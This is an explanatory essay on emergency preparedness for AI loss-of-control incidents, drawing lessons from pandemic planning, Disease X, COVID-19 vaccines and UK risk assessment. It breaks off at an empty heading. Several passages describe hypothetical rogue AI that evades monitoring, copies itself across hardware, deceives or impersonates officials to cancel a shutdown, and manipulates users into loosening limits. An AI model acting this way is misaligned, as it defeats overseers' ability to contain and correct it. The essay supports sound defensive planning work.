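# Preparing emergency responses for AI systems that have not yet been built

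## What does it mean to prepare for an AI system that does not exist yet?

AI emergency preparedness is the work that governments and companies do in advance so that they can notice, stop and recover from sudden, serious harm by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Health ministries similarly plan for epidemics without knowing the pathogen, which the World Health Organization calls Disease X as a placeholder, and computer security teams plan for break-ins without knowing the intruder. Those planners can study many past epidemics and break-ins. There is no such record for the AI emergency that worries planners most, in which people can no longer control a system at all, and the system that would cause it may not exist yet.

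### Models, weights and compute

The plans concern general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program, interpret images and operate a computer. Each is built around a model, a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths when the model makes mistakes, so nobody writes its behavior by hand. These strengths are numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

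An AI system is a model plus the software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. In an AI agent, the software also lets the model make plans, use tools and act with little supervision. The difference between a model and a system matters in an emergency because withdrawing a product only switches off the system. The model's weights are still on the company's servers, and on the servers of anyone who copied them.

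"Compute" means the chips, servers and data centers used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model takes far less. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, who judge that a thief with the weights could in some cases use the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. Newer "reasoning" models do use extra compute on intermediate steps before they answer, and running many copies takes far more hardware than running one. Still, even if a government could block every large training run, that would not stop anyone from running a model that had already been trained.

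### Prevention, and what comes after it fails

Prevention includes testing a model before release, training it to behave as its developers intend, and guarding its weights against theft. Response begins when prevention has failed. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) criticizes the literature on losing control of AI for dealing almost exclusively with prevention.

The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2012, starts from the observation that some risk remains whatever controls an organization puts in place. It sets out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards that feeds into the next round of preparation. The phases overlap in practice. A team cleaning malicious software off one machine may find that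 others have it too and have to return to detection.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide for NIST, partly because incidents have changed. In 2012 they were fairly rare, narrow in scope and usually over in a day or two, so a separate team could deal with them one at a time. Now they are frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months. The new guide therefore treats preparation (under the headings govern, identify and protect) as part of an organization's ordinary risk management, and reserves detect, respond and recover for the incident itself. It also leaves out detailed instructions, because the details change too often and vary too much between technologies for one document to stay current. If that is true in a field that handles real incidents all the time, a step-by-step manual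 for an AI system nobody has seen is unlikely to stay useful, and a list of the things somebody must be able to do is more likely to.

For AI, Gruetzemacher arranges that list as detection, verification, containment, threat neutralization and recovery. In detection, engineers at a cloud company might notice computing jobs that no customer admits to starting. Verification means establishing that an AI system is behind the jobs, rather than a billing error or a human thief. Containment means stopping the system from acting or spreading further, say by cutting the affected machines off from the network. Containment can succeed even if the system survives, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Threat neutralization means finding and disabling any remaining copies. This has to happen before anyone lifts the containment measures, or the emergency will resume roughly where it left off. Recovery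 means repairing the damage, including damage done by the response, such as by restoring a hospital's network after a containment order shut it down.

Wasil and colleagues add a step, escalation, between detection and response. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell. Or the official might tell a superior who does not see why an AI system that is good at AI research is a matter of national security.

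### Loss of control

Most of these plans center on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for situations in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". A rogue AI is a system responsible for such a situation. Loss of control would require three things: systems with the capabilities to undermine control (evading monitoring, carrying out long plans, copying themselves to new hardware), a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough, though laboratory tests had shown early signs of these capabilities. The break-ins by AI agents during security tests came later, in 2026. Some experts think loss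 of control is implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), defines loss of control more broadly than the Safety Report does. Its definition covers any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It does not require that control be hard to regain. If an agent blacked out a region for a night before the grid's operators easily switched the agent off, that could be a loss of control under RAND's definition, but under the Safety Report's it would be a grave malfunction of another kind.

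The definition of loss of control matters because a response plan needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that sets a given response in motion. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organization Apollo Research, fear that without a usable definition officials will raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the results to distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, which for them means extinction. Emergency response is mostly useful in bounded cases. Gruetzemacher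 reaches a similar conclusion from the Safety Report's definition. Where regaining control is impossible, heereafter sees no use for a response plan, only for measures taken beforehand, which might turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one.

Loss of control also differs from misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, as when a criminal gang uses one to write malicious code. In a misuse case, responders have a person to arrest and perhaps an account to close, but with a rogue AI they may have neither. The two can overlap. Someone might direct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that people should not restrict it, and a thief who runs stolen weights without safeguards may lose control of them.

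### What a planner can know in advance

Someone who writes a response plan today does not know what the future system will be able to do. Ordinary security barriers may hold a system that cannot find new flaws in software, but they may fail against one that can. The planner also does not know how fast events will move. Gruetzemacher thinks that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. The number of copies is unknown too. Engineers can isolate one copy in one building, but a swarm of fairly simple agents on cloud servers and household devices would be hard to eradicate because it would be in so many places.

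The system's aims also matter. Gruetzemacher separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, several AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, with no intention behind it, and the trouble stops once something breaks the connection between them. For this he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges. In an adversarial incident, the system works against the response, so he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until someone has verified that it is safe to step down. If a planner mistook an adversarial incident for an accidental one, a breaker built to reset quickly would give the adversary access to its machines again.

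Studying present systems will reduce some of this uncertainty but not remove it. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to events, because nobody can know AI's exact trajectory. They add that governments often foresaw the trends behind past shocks but failed to plan for the hardest form those trends could take.

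Some things are likelier to hold. A future system will need chips to run on and electricity to power them. It will need its weights, and it will need networks if it is to affect anything much beyond its own building. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies": data centers, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. In his view a system operating worldwide would need all five, while some of them alone might sustain one locally. (Production and robots presumably matter most to a system that has to maintain its own hardware without human help.)

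An emergency response might be called capability-agnostic if it is meant to work whatever the AI system can do. Such a response acts on what the system needs in order to run. For example, people can cut the power to a data center without understanding or outwitting the model running there.

How much this helps depends on what exactly the system needs. It almost certainly needs chips, but it is much less certain that the authorities could find, reach and switch off those chips in time. Gruetzemacher concedes that his own middle tier of measures, such as shutting down chosen computing clusters, relies on the system using infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and that a sophisticated adversary might have moved to consumer devices instead. Technical trends may make this problem worse. The Safety Report describes ways of spreading training and use across many sites, and of cheaply training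 smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, both of which reduce the dependence on big central facilities. A system could also avoid being switched off by deceiving or persuading the person who gives the order.

So a response can work regardless of some AI capabilities while depending heavily on others. For each response, planners should ask what must be true of the system for it to work: where the system runs, how many copies there are, how quickly it acts, and what it can do to the people in charge.

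### Where the idea came from

In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early extended case to the US federal government for AI emergency preparedness. They start from five assumptions: AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research; systems could acquire capabilities that threaten national security; systems could become agents with goals; capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them; and developers might be unable to control what goals the agents have. They argue that many leading researchers find these assumptions plausible, without asserting that all five are true. They add that full agreement may not come until an emergency is dangerously close, and that a plausible threat to national security deserves preparation even when its exact likelihood is unknown.

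That argument is enough to put AI on the list of things a government should prepare for. It does not show how much to spend, since many dangers are plausible. Wasil and colleagues also say that governments can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This seems right for the hotlines and drills they recommend, but much less so for their proposal of a possible ban on publishing the weights of certain models.

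In the first of their three scenarios, a company hands much of its AI research to an AI system, which improves faster than the staff can follow until they lose control of it. The plan is for the government to halt development, secure the weights and bring experts together in the first 48 hours after the warning signs. In the second scenario, a foreign state steals the weights, and in the third, a company publishes them and users find a way around the safeguards against making biological weapons. For these two, the plan relies almost entirely on prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" weights. Even the 48-hour plan works only if the system is still on machines its developer controls and someone raises the alarm before it has gathered the resources to resist.

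In September 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice as part of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and issued a statement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, reproduces its recommendations in full. The scientists asked states to agree on measures to prepare for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale", and to create an international body to ensure that a minimum set of these measures was in place, including model registration and tripwires. They also wanted experts and safety authorities to establish incident reporting and contingency plans. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account of the meeting, the reason was that highly capable systems were likely within decades and might arrive at any moment. The statement did not specify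 what the contingency plans should contain.

In more detailed work from 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and doubted that firewalls and malware detection would be enough to contain such a loss. They asked developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures, but warned that these may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

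Because the role of AI capabilities and propensities in a loss of control is still poorly understood, Stix and colleagues plan around people's decisions about where to deploy a system, which tools and resources to give it, and what to authorize it to do. For instance, an AI system that schedules maintenance at a power station may need to read the sensors but doesn't need permission to open the breakers. Most of these measures are preventive, though Stix and colleagues also call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. The approach relies on people keeping to the limits they have set, and Stix and colleagues warn that a highly advanced system might manipulate its users into loosening those limits.

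## How did public health prepare for an unknown disease, and did it work?

Epidemic planners took up this problem years before AI planners did, and they have since seen how some of their answers worked in practice. In 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a research plan for diseases that could cause an emergency and had no good vaccine or drug. The list in WHO (2018) included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika, and two diseases caused by coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. It also included "Disease X", which stood for a previously unknown pathogen that could cause a major emergency.

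Money for Lassa fever can go to a Lassa vaccine, but nobody can commission a vaccine against Disease X. A funder who takes that entry seriously has to pay for things that would help against many pathogens. (Emergency managers call this all-hazards planning when they extend it to floods, fires and attacks.)

Planners assume that Disease X will be caused by a virus whose relatives scientists already know. The *Module 1 report* of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 (Hallett, 2024) cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry over 1.5 million viruses that scientists have yet to describe, roughly half of which could infect people. That is too many to study one at a time, but they belong to far fewer families. According to *DISEASE X*, an explainer by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, scientists think the next new disease will very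 probably come from one of around 25 virus families that have already made people ill.

### Prototypes and platforms

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a recognizable piece of a pathogen, called an antigen, so that the body responds faster to the pathogen itself. Related viruses tend to have similar parts. All coronaviruses, for instance, enter cells using a protein called the spike, so a researcher who can make a good antigen from one coronavirus's spike knows roughly where to start with the next. Vaccine researchers therefore closely study a prototype pathogen from a family, hoping that most of what they learn will apply to its relatives.

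The WHO adopted this approach in 2024. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 virus families and one group of bacteria, for its *Pathogens prioritization* (2024). According to CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research*, they wanted research on whole families as well as particular pathogens, with the prototypes as guides.

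In its strategy for 2027 to 2031, CEPI (2026) describes a "vaccine library" for each virus family it covers. Each library starts with the viruses' genetic sequences, the proteins they use to attach to cells, and software for designing antigens. For some viruses, researchers will also design antigens and check them in the laboratory. They will develop a smaller number into experimental vaccines and test them in animals and people. *Initiation of a coronavirus vaccine library* (2026) provides a starting list for coronaviruses, prioritizing 26 by their risk of jumping to humans, the feasibility of a vaccine, and how well they represent the family tree.

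CEPI expects its library to cover about 75% of the virus families that experts rate as most dangerous. The library leaves out the influenza family, the polio family, and the family that includes Zika and dengue. CEPI calls these strategic gaps and says more money could help fill them. If Disease X came from one of these families, the library would give much less of a head start.

A vaccine platform is a technology for turning an antigen into doses, and it stays largely the same when the target changes. In an mRNA vaccine, tiny droplets of fat carry genetic instructions into the body's cells, which make the antigen. To target another virus, developers rewrite the instructions and keep the rest of the process. The University of Oxford's ChAdOx1 platform delivers its instructions inside a harmless virus instead.

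The more of the process developers can reuse, the more time they save. On some platforms they can reuse only research, and on others the factory process too. CEPI expects the largest savings where regulators have already licensed a vaccine made the same way. The first mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 had no licensed predecessor and took just under a year to reach authorization, while versions for later strains took as little as two to three months. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by the platform, because researchers had already studied the virus intensively when they developed the later versions.

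Factories and trial sites also have to be ready, perhaps for decades, for an event that may not come. CEPI's solution is to keep them in regular use, so that a factory that makes a commercial vaccine in ordinary years has trained staff and working equipment when an emergency begins. Rwanda started a trial of a Marburg virus vaccine 10 days after it detected an outbreak in 2024, and CEPI attributes that speed to the country's wider preparations as well as its access to experimental doses.

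In 2021 CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, a target of developing and authorizing safe, effective vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Governments and industry have since adopted the target, and governments have extended it to tests and treatments.

### From genome to vaccine in 326 days

Hallett counts COVID-19 as a Disease X, so its vaccines are the best available test of the approach. On January 11, 2020, the virologist Edward Holmes posted the new virus's genome online on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai. Two days later, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the company Moderna settled on the sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received it on March 16, 65 days after the genome was posted. Large trials of Moderna's vaccine, and of a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech, began on July 27. The UK authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine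 on December 2, 326 days after the genome was posted. The United States authorized it on December 11 and Moderna's a week later.

Designing the vaccine took two days because researchers had already solved the hard part while working on MERS. A coronavirus's spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine should present the spike to the immune system in the shape it has before fusion, but a spike on its own tends to flip out of that shape. In 2017 a team including Barney Graham of the NIH, Jason McLellan and Andrew Ward reported that it could hold the MERS spike in the earlier shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, a stiffer one. The same change worked on the SARS spike, and both mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used it. Oxford had also already tested a MERS vaccine, built on its ChAdOx1 platform, in human volunteers.

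MERS had in effect served as the prototype for COVID-19. This is strong evidence that studying one member of a virus family can help with another, but COVID-19 was a favorable case. SARS had drawn attention to coronaviruses 17 years earlier, and the spike protein turned out to be a good target. HIV has been much harder. Scientists identified it in the early 1980s and sequenced it soon afterwards, and it has killed more than 40 million people, but it still had no licensed vaccine when COVID-19 arrived. A vaccine platform can deliver an antigen quickly, but it doesn't help much until researchers have found one that works.

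Another test began in May 2026, when health authorities declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In theory, this should have been easier to handle than a Disease X. Bundibugyo was already known, and CEPI was already working on its virus family. A licensed vaccine, Ervebo, existed for a related virus, the one that caused the West African Ebola epidemic.

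The early steps were quick. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI activated six standing networks of laboratories, trial experts and manufacturers within three days of the declaration, and funded three vaccines within two weeks. The first volunteers received a dose 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, so they have an interest in this comparison. In 2020 the first dose took 65 days, though that count began with a published genome rather than a reported case.

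At day 100 there was no approved vaccine against the virus. A trial to test whether vaccines prevent the disease began on October 26, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo, a vaccine for a related virus, and will show whether that vaccine also protects against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine, the first designed for Bundibugyo, joined the trial on November 30, more than six months after the declaration. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

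Manufacturing does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Serum Institute of India needed 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials, and has since produced about 620,000 doses. Lurie and Kelland point instead to slow funding, as CEPI was still looking for $128 million in August. They also point to case reporting and contact tracing too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign. A response depends on several steps, and CEPI had prepared some of them much better than others.

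Funding was already falling before the outbreak. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, concluded that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States, the UK, Germany and France had cut their health and research budgets, and the US government had closed a vaccine program and a group of antiviral research centers. The secretariat's companion summary, *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report* (2026), found most candidate products stuck at Phase 1, the first stage of human trials. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

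### The UK's plan for influenza

Even a fast vaccine takes months, so through most of 2020 governments had to rely on testing, isolation and restrictions on daily life. Hallett concluded that the UK, which had a reputation as one of the best-prepared countries, had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

In the UK government's 2019 risk assessment, planners assumed that an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people. For any other new infectious disease, they assumed about 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. They had not planned for a disease other than influenza that could spread on the scale of COVID-19. By June 2023, the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19.

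Officials thought the influenza scenario would represent all pandemics well enough, but its assumptions did not hold for every pathogen. The planners assumed that large numbers of people would fall ill, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. As a result, the UK had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand to pandemic scale.

The SARS scenario did include contact tracing, but it failed because it assumed that basic tracing would control an outbreak. That was reasonable for SARS, in which infection without symptoms was not widespread. Such infections were widespread in COVID-19, so health workers who started from visibly sick patients would have missed much of the spread.

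Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the officials' approach at the inquiry. She said that nobody could plan for everything, that the system was meant to identify useful response capabilities and adapt them quickly as events unfolded, and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Hallett agrees with expert witnesses that it would be unreasonable to expect full preparation for a hypothetical epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. But she argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

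This criticism of forecasting seems only partly right to me, because adding a coronavirus scenario might just have produced a second plan as narrow as the first.

Hallett goes further and wants planners to use a range of scenarios for each risk, give less weight to how likely each one is, and concentrate on the characteristics that make a pathogen dangerous, such as whether people become infectious before they have symptoms. They would need to ask which characteristics would defeat each measure, but would not need to guess which virus will come next.

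The planners also neglected the effects of the response itself, so ministers had to weigh the harm of a lockdown for the first time during the emergency. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in the UK's economic output between February and April 2020, and that official risk assessments still did not fully assess such measures.

### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

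The UK's reputation rested partly on the Global Health Security Index, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produces with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The index scores 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The first edition appeared in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic, and ranked the United States first and the UK second. Both countries later had very large numbers of deaths.

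Researchers soon compared the scores with death rates. If preparedness saves lives, higher scores should go with fewer deaths, giving a negative correlation. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* instead found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, using deaths up to July 1, 2020. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found a stronger positive correlation of 0.52 early on in the larger European Union countries and the UK. That correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021.

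Better-prepared countries seemed to fare worse early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a result that depended a good deal on how countries counted deaths. A country with good laboratories identifies more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it looks worse than a country that misses them. Well-prepared countries also tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute the result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier.

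*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows how correcting for missing data and age changes the link between preparedness and deaths. It compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant. Using reported deaths, each 10% increase in the preparedness index was associated with a death rate 1.03 times as high, which is practically no difference. Adjusting for missing data lowered the ratio to 0.93, and also adjusting for age lowered it to 0.90, or about 10% fewer deaths. The margin of error for that last ratio runs from 0.81 to 1.00, so it barely excludes no effect, if at all. The link was clearer at 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84.

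A more recent analysis again makes the index look less useful. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used excess mortality, which compares all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so it does not depend on doctors recording the cause correctly. Across 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. They conclude that the index mostly reflects a country's general wealth and institutions. Higher scores in two of its six categories, early detection and the wider risk environment, were still associated with lower mortality in 2021.

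This study is also limited, because it uses the 2021 edition of the index, compiled after the pandemic had begun, and because dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect. On balance, the claim that preparedness made things worse seems to rest on an artifact, but there is only weak evidence that a high score saved lives beyond what wealth would have done anyway. It is much harder to score whether a country's plan fits the next pathogen, or whether ministers will use it in time, than to record that the country has a plan and a laboratory.

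### Can anyone predict the next pathogen?

Some scientists hoped to find Disease X before it caused an outbreak. From 2009 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded PREDICT, a program costing about $200 million that looked for new viruses in wildlife and trained laboratory staff in dozens of countries. Some of the people involved then proposed a Global Virome Project, which would spend more than a billion dollars to find most of the unknown viruses that might infect humans.

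In a 2018 article in *Nature*, Edward Holmes (who would later post the COVID-19 genome), Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued that such surveys could not predict pandemics. Animals carry an enormous number of viruses, and very few have ever caused an epidemic in people. With so few examples, no one could use a catalog of sequences to predict which virus would be next. The three scientists wanted the money spent on monitoring for infections in people who live and work close to animals, because an outbreak would first appear among them.

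Others worried that the search was dangerous. In 2021 USAID announced DEEP VZN, a loose successor with a budget of $125 million that would collect thousands of viruses and identify those that might threaten people. Critics, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, warned that field or laboratory workers could infect themselves, and that a published list of the most dangerous viruses would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. USAID ended the program early, in 2023.

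Defenders of virus hunting reply that it can be useful without identifying the next pandemic virus in advance. Knowing which kinds of virus circulate where can help to rank risks, and the laboratories are useful whichever virus emerges. A Thai laboratory that had worked with PREDICT identified the first COVID-19 case outside China in January 2020. PREDICT scientists at the University of California, Davis also built SpillOver, a tool that ranks viruses by their risk to people. It ranked the COVID-19 virus near the top, although the virus was already known to be dangerous by then. CEPI now supports a continuation of that work to help decide which virus families to invest in.

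The Thai laboratory is good evidence for the value of laboratories, and Holmes and his colleagues would presumably agree. PREDICT found many new coronaviruses, but not the one that caused the pandemic. Vaccine developers did not need that virus to be found in advance because they already knew the coronavirus family. Much of the disagreement is about how precise a forecast must be to be worth funding, and for vaccines a fairly coarse one was enough.

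### What carries over to AI

AI planners could treat today's models as prototypes. Future systems will probably inherit much from present ones, so planners may learn something about a model's successors from experiments on how it evades monitoring. But viruses in a family resemble each other because they share an ancestor, and evolution tends to preserve the parts a virus needs. AI developers can replace a design whenever they find a better one, so a lesson from a 2026 model might hold for one year or for ten.

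The timescales differ even more. A hundred days would be very fast for a vaccine, but someone with the weights and suitable hardware can start another copy of a model in minutes. If a system is spreading that quickly, responders can use only what they have already built and tested. The Bundibugyo outbreak suggests that every step of the response has to be ready, including the money and the people with authority to act, because a fast start did not make up for slow later steps.

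A virus also evolves without planning. It can come to evade immunity, but it cannot read the response plan or talk a health minister out of a lockdown. An AI system might do both, which makes some good public health practices awkward to copy. For example, Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of every emergency exercise within three months, so that outsiders can see what went wrong. Publishing the weaknesses found in an AI exercise would also reveal them to future AI systems, because developers train those systems on public text.

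In other ways, planning for an AI emergency is easier. A virus reproduces inside people, while a model needs chips and power, which can be shut off, and large data centers are hard to hide. The developer is usually known and may be able to supply the weights, logs and engineers who know how the system works, whereas epidemic investigators may spend years looking for a virus's origin. These advantages shrink if the developer has published the weights, or if copies are running on machines whose owners don't know about them.

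The closest existing thing to a vaccine platform for AI may be the update system of antivirus software. A security company can send a new detection rule to millions of computers within hours, using the same channel each time and changing only the description of the threat. For a rogue AI, a description of the file that holds its weights, or of the traffic between its copies, might take the place of the antigen.

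But this would work only if responders could find something stable to describe, and AI still has no well-understood target comparable to the coronavirus spike. A fingerprint of the weights file stops matching after a trivial change to the weights, much as a vaccine can lose its effect when a virus mutates. A rule based on behavior is harder to evade, but it needs examples of the behavior and may also block legitimate software. A channel for delivering updates exists, but the updates would have to reach the affected machines, and a system that controls a machine could block them.

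Without such a target, the first response to an unfamiliar AI system would look more like a lockdown than a vaccine. Keeping people apart requires little knowledge of the virus, just as cutting the power to a data center requires little knowledge of what the AI system can do. Both measures can do great harm to the people they are meant to protect. Before 2020, the UK had not worked out how much harm a lockdown would do. People planning for AI emergencies can start now, for example by finding out which hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the data centers that an emergency order would close.

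## How can planners choose what to build without predicting the threat?

Suppose a minister orders a large data center to shut down because an AI system inside it is out of control. Someone has to reach the site's operators in the middle of the night, settle which ministry is in charge, help a hospital work without the records it stored there, and tell the public what is happening. Hardly any of this requires knowledge of AI, and the same officials would do much the same things after a flood.

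The disaster sociologist Enrico Quarantelli distinguished between the demands created by a particular hazard and those created by responding to any disaster. Responders need boats for a flood and tests for an epidemic, but in both cases they also need communication, a chain of command, and people and supplies in the right place. His paper *Ten Criteria For Evaluating the Management of Community Disasters*, which draws on some 40 years of field research, lists telling these two kinds of demand apart as the first criterion of good management.

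All-hazards planning starts with the demands that any response makes, because planners can be sure of facing them. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that nobody can perfectly predict how risks will unfold, so the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams for use in any emergency. Planning for specific threats can also make a country less prepared for others. UK Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, cites cybersecurity professor Tim Watson, who told the committee that optimizing for a list of specified disasters often damages general resilience. For example, a ministry might pay for a better flood barrier by cutting the spare staff it would need in every other emergency.

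But all-hazards planning does not cover everything. In 2020 the UK had committees and press conferences but no system for tracing contacts on the scale it needed. The shared functions also depend on the hazard not interfering with them on purpose. That is usually a safe assumption, but an AI system could call an engineer in the minister's voice and cancel the shutdown. For an AI emergency, even the telephone list may need features that flood planners would not think of, such as a code that lets the engineer check who is calling.

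In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea at a later stage. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and look for ways to reduce the resulting harm. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff email addresses harder to find, restrict who can open sensitive files, or limit the damage from a theft, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. For attacks on infrastructure, their suggestions include spare systems and rapid repair plans.

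The later such a measure takes effect, the less its planners need to know about the AI system. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can get through a week's network failure, whatever caused it. However, working on paper does not stop the AI system, so it helps only if the harm stops or slows down within that week.

### Why likelihood rankings leave out new threats

Even with all-hazards planning, a government must decide which specialized response capabilities to buy. Officials usually predict, then act. They list the threats, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for those that rank worst.

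For the UK's classified National Security Risk Assessment, whose public version is the National Risk Register, each government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of its risks and scores it for likelihood and impact. In the 2019 assessment, according to a House of Lords committee, each extra point on the five-point likelihood scale meant a risk was ten times as likely. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note that experts disagree about AI timelines by orders of magnitude. Two advisers who differed by a factor of a hundred on the chance of an AI emergency would score it two points apart on that scale, which could determine whether planners treat it as a priority.

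A new threat also had to qualify for the list. Under the older method, according to a description published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), there had to be a credible possibility that the risk would occur within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. Attacks could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry them out and that the country was vulnerable. Officials set aside risks that fell below these thresholds or that they had too little evidence to assess.

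For AI, the lack of evidence was probably a bigger obstacle than the 1 in 100,000 threshold. Mengesha and colleagues cite forecasts that put extreme AI risks well above that threshold, but nobody can support those forecasts with a record of past cases, as an insurer could for floods. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the Lords committee that the UK was likely to be poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

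The government has partly relaxed the two-year limit, though Mengesha and colleagues describe it as still in force. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), by its 2022 assessment the government was looking five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious threats, which can change faster. It is unclear which period would apply to a rogue AI, which might begin as a developer's accident and then behave like an attacker.

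The larger obstacle now is how the government classifies AI. Its 2026 guide separates acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic ones, which cause harm over many years. It lists AI as chronic, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so AI appears in the register as making cyberattacks faster and easier. An emergency in which the AI system is the adversary fits neither category well. By contrast, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has its own entry, with an estimated likelihood of 5 to 25%. Planners know as little about the next pathogen as about the next AI system, but they know how often pandemics have happened.

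The UK government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its 2019 method, and the academy's *Building resilience* recommends that planners consider several scenarios for each risk and give less weight to likelihood. It also favors "least-regrets" planning, which means choosing the measures planners would regret least, however things turn out. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, a 2026 Cabinet Office report, promises changes to the method from 2027, after a review that is considering multiple scenarios.

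Using more scenarios does not help much if they are alike. In the mid-2000s the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to work out which response capabilities the country needed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism; the others were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The resulting list leaned toward capabilities needed after an attack, and still did long after the threats had changed.

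### Monitor and adapt

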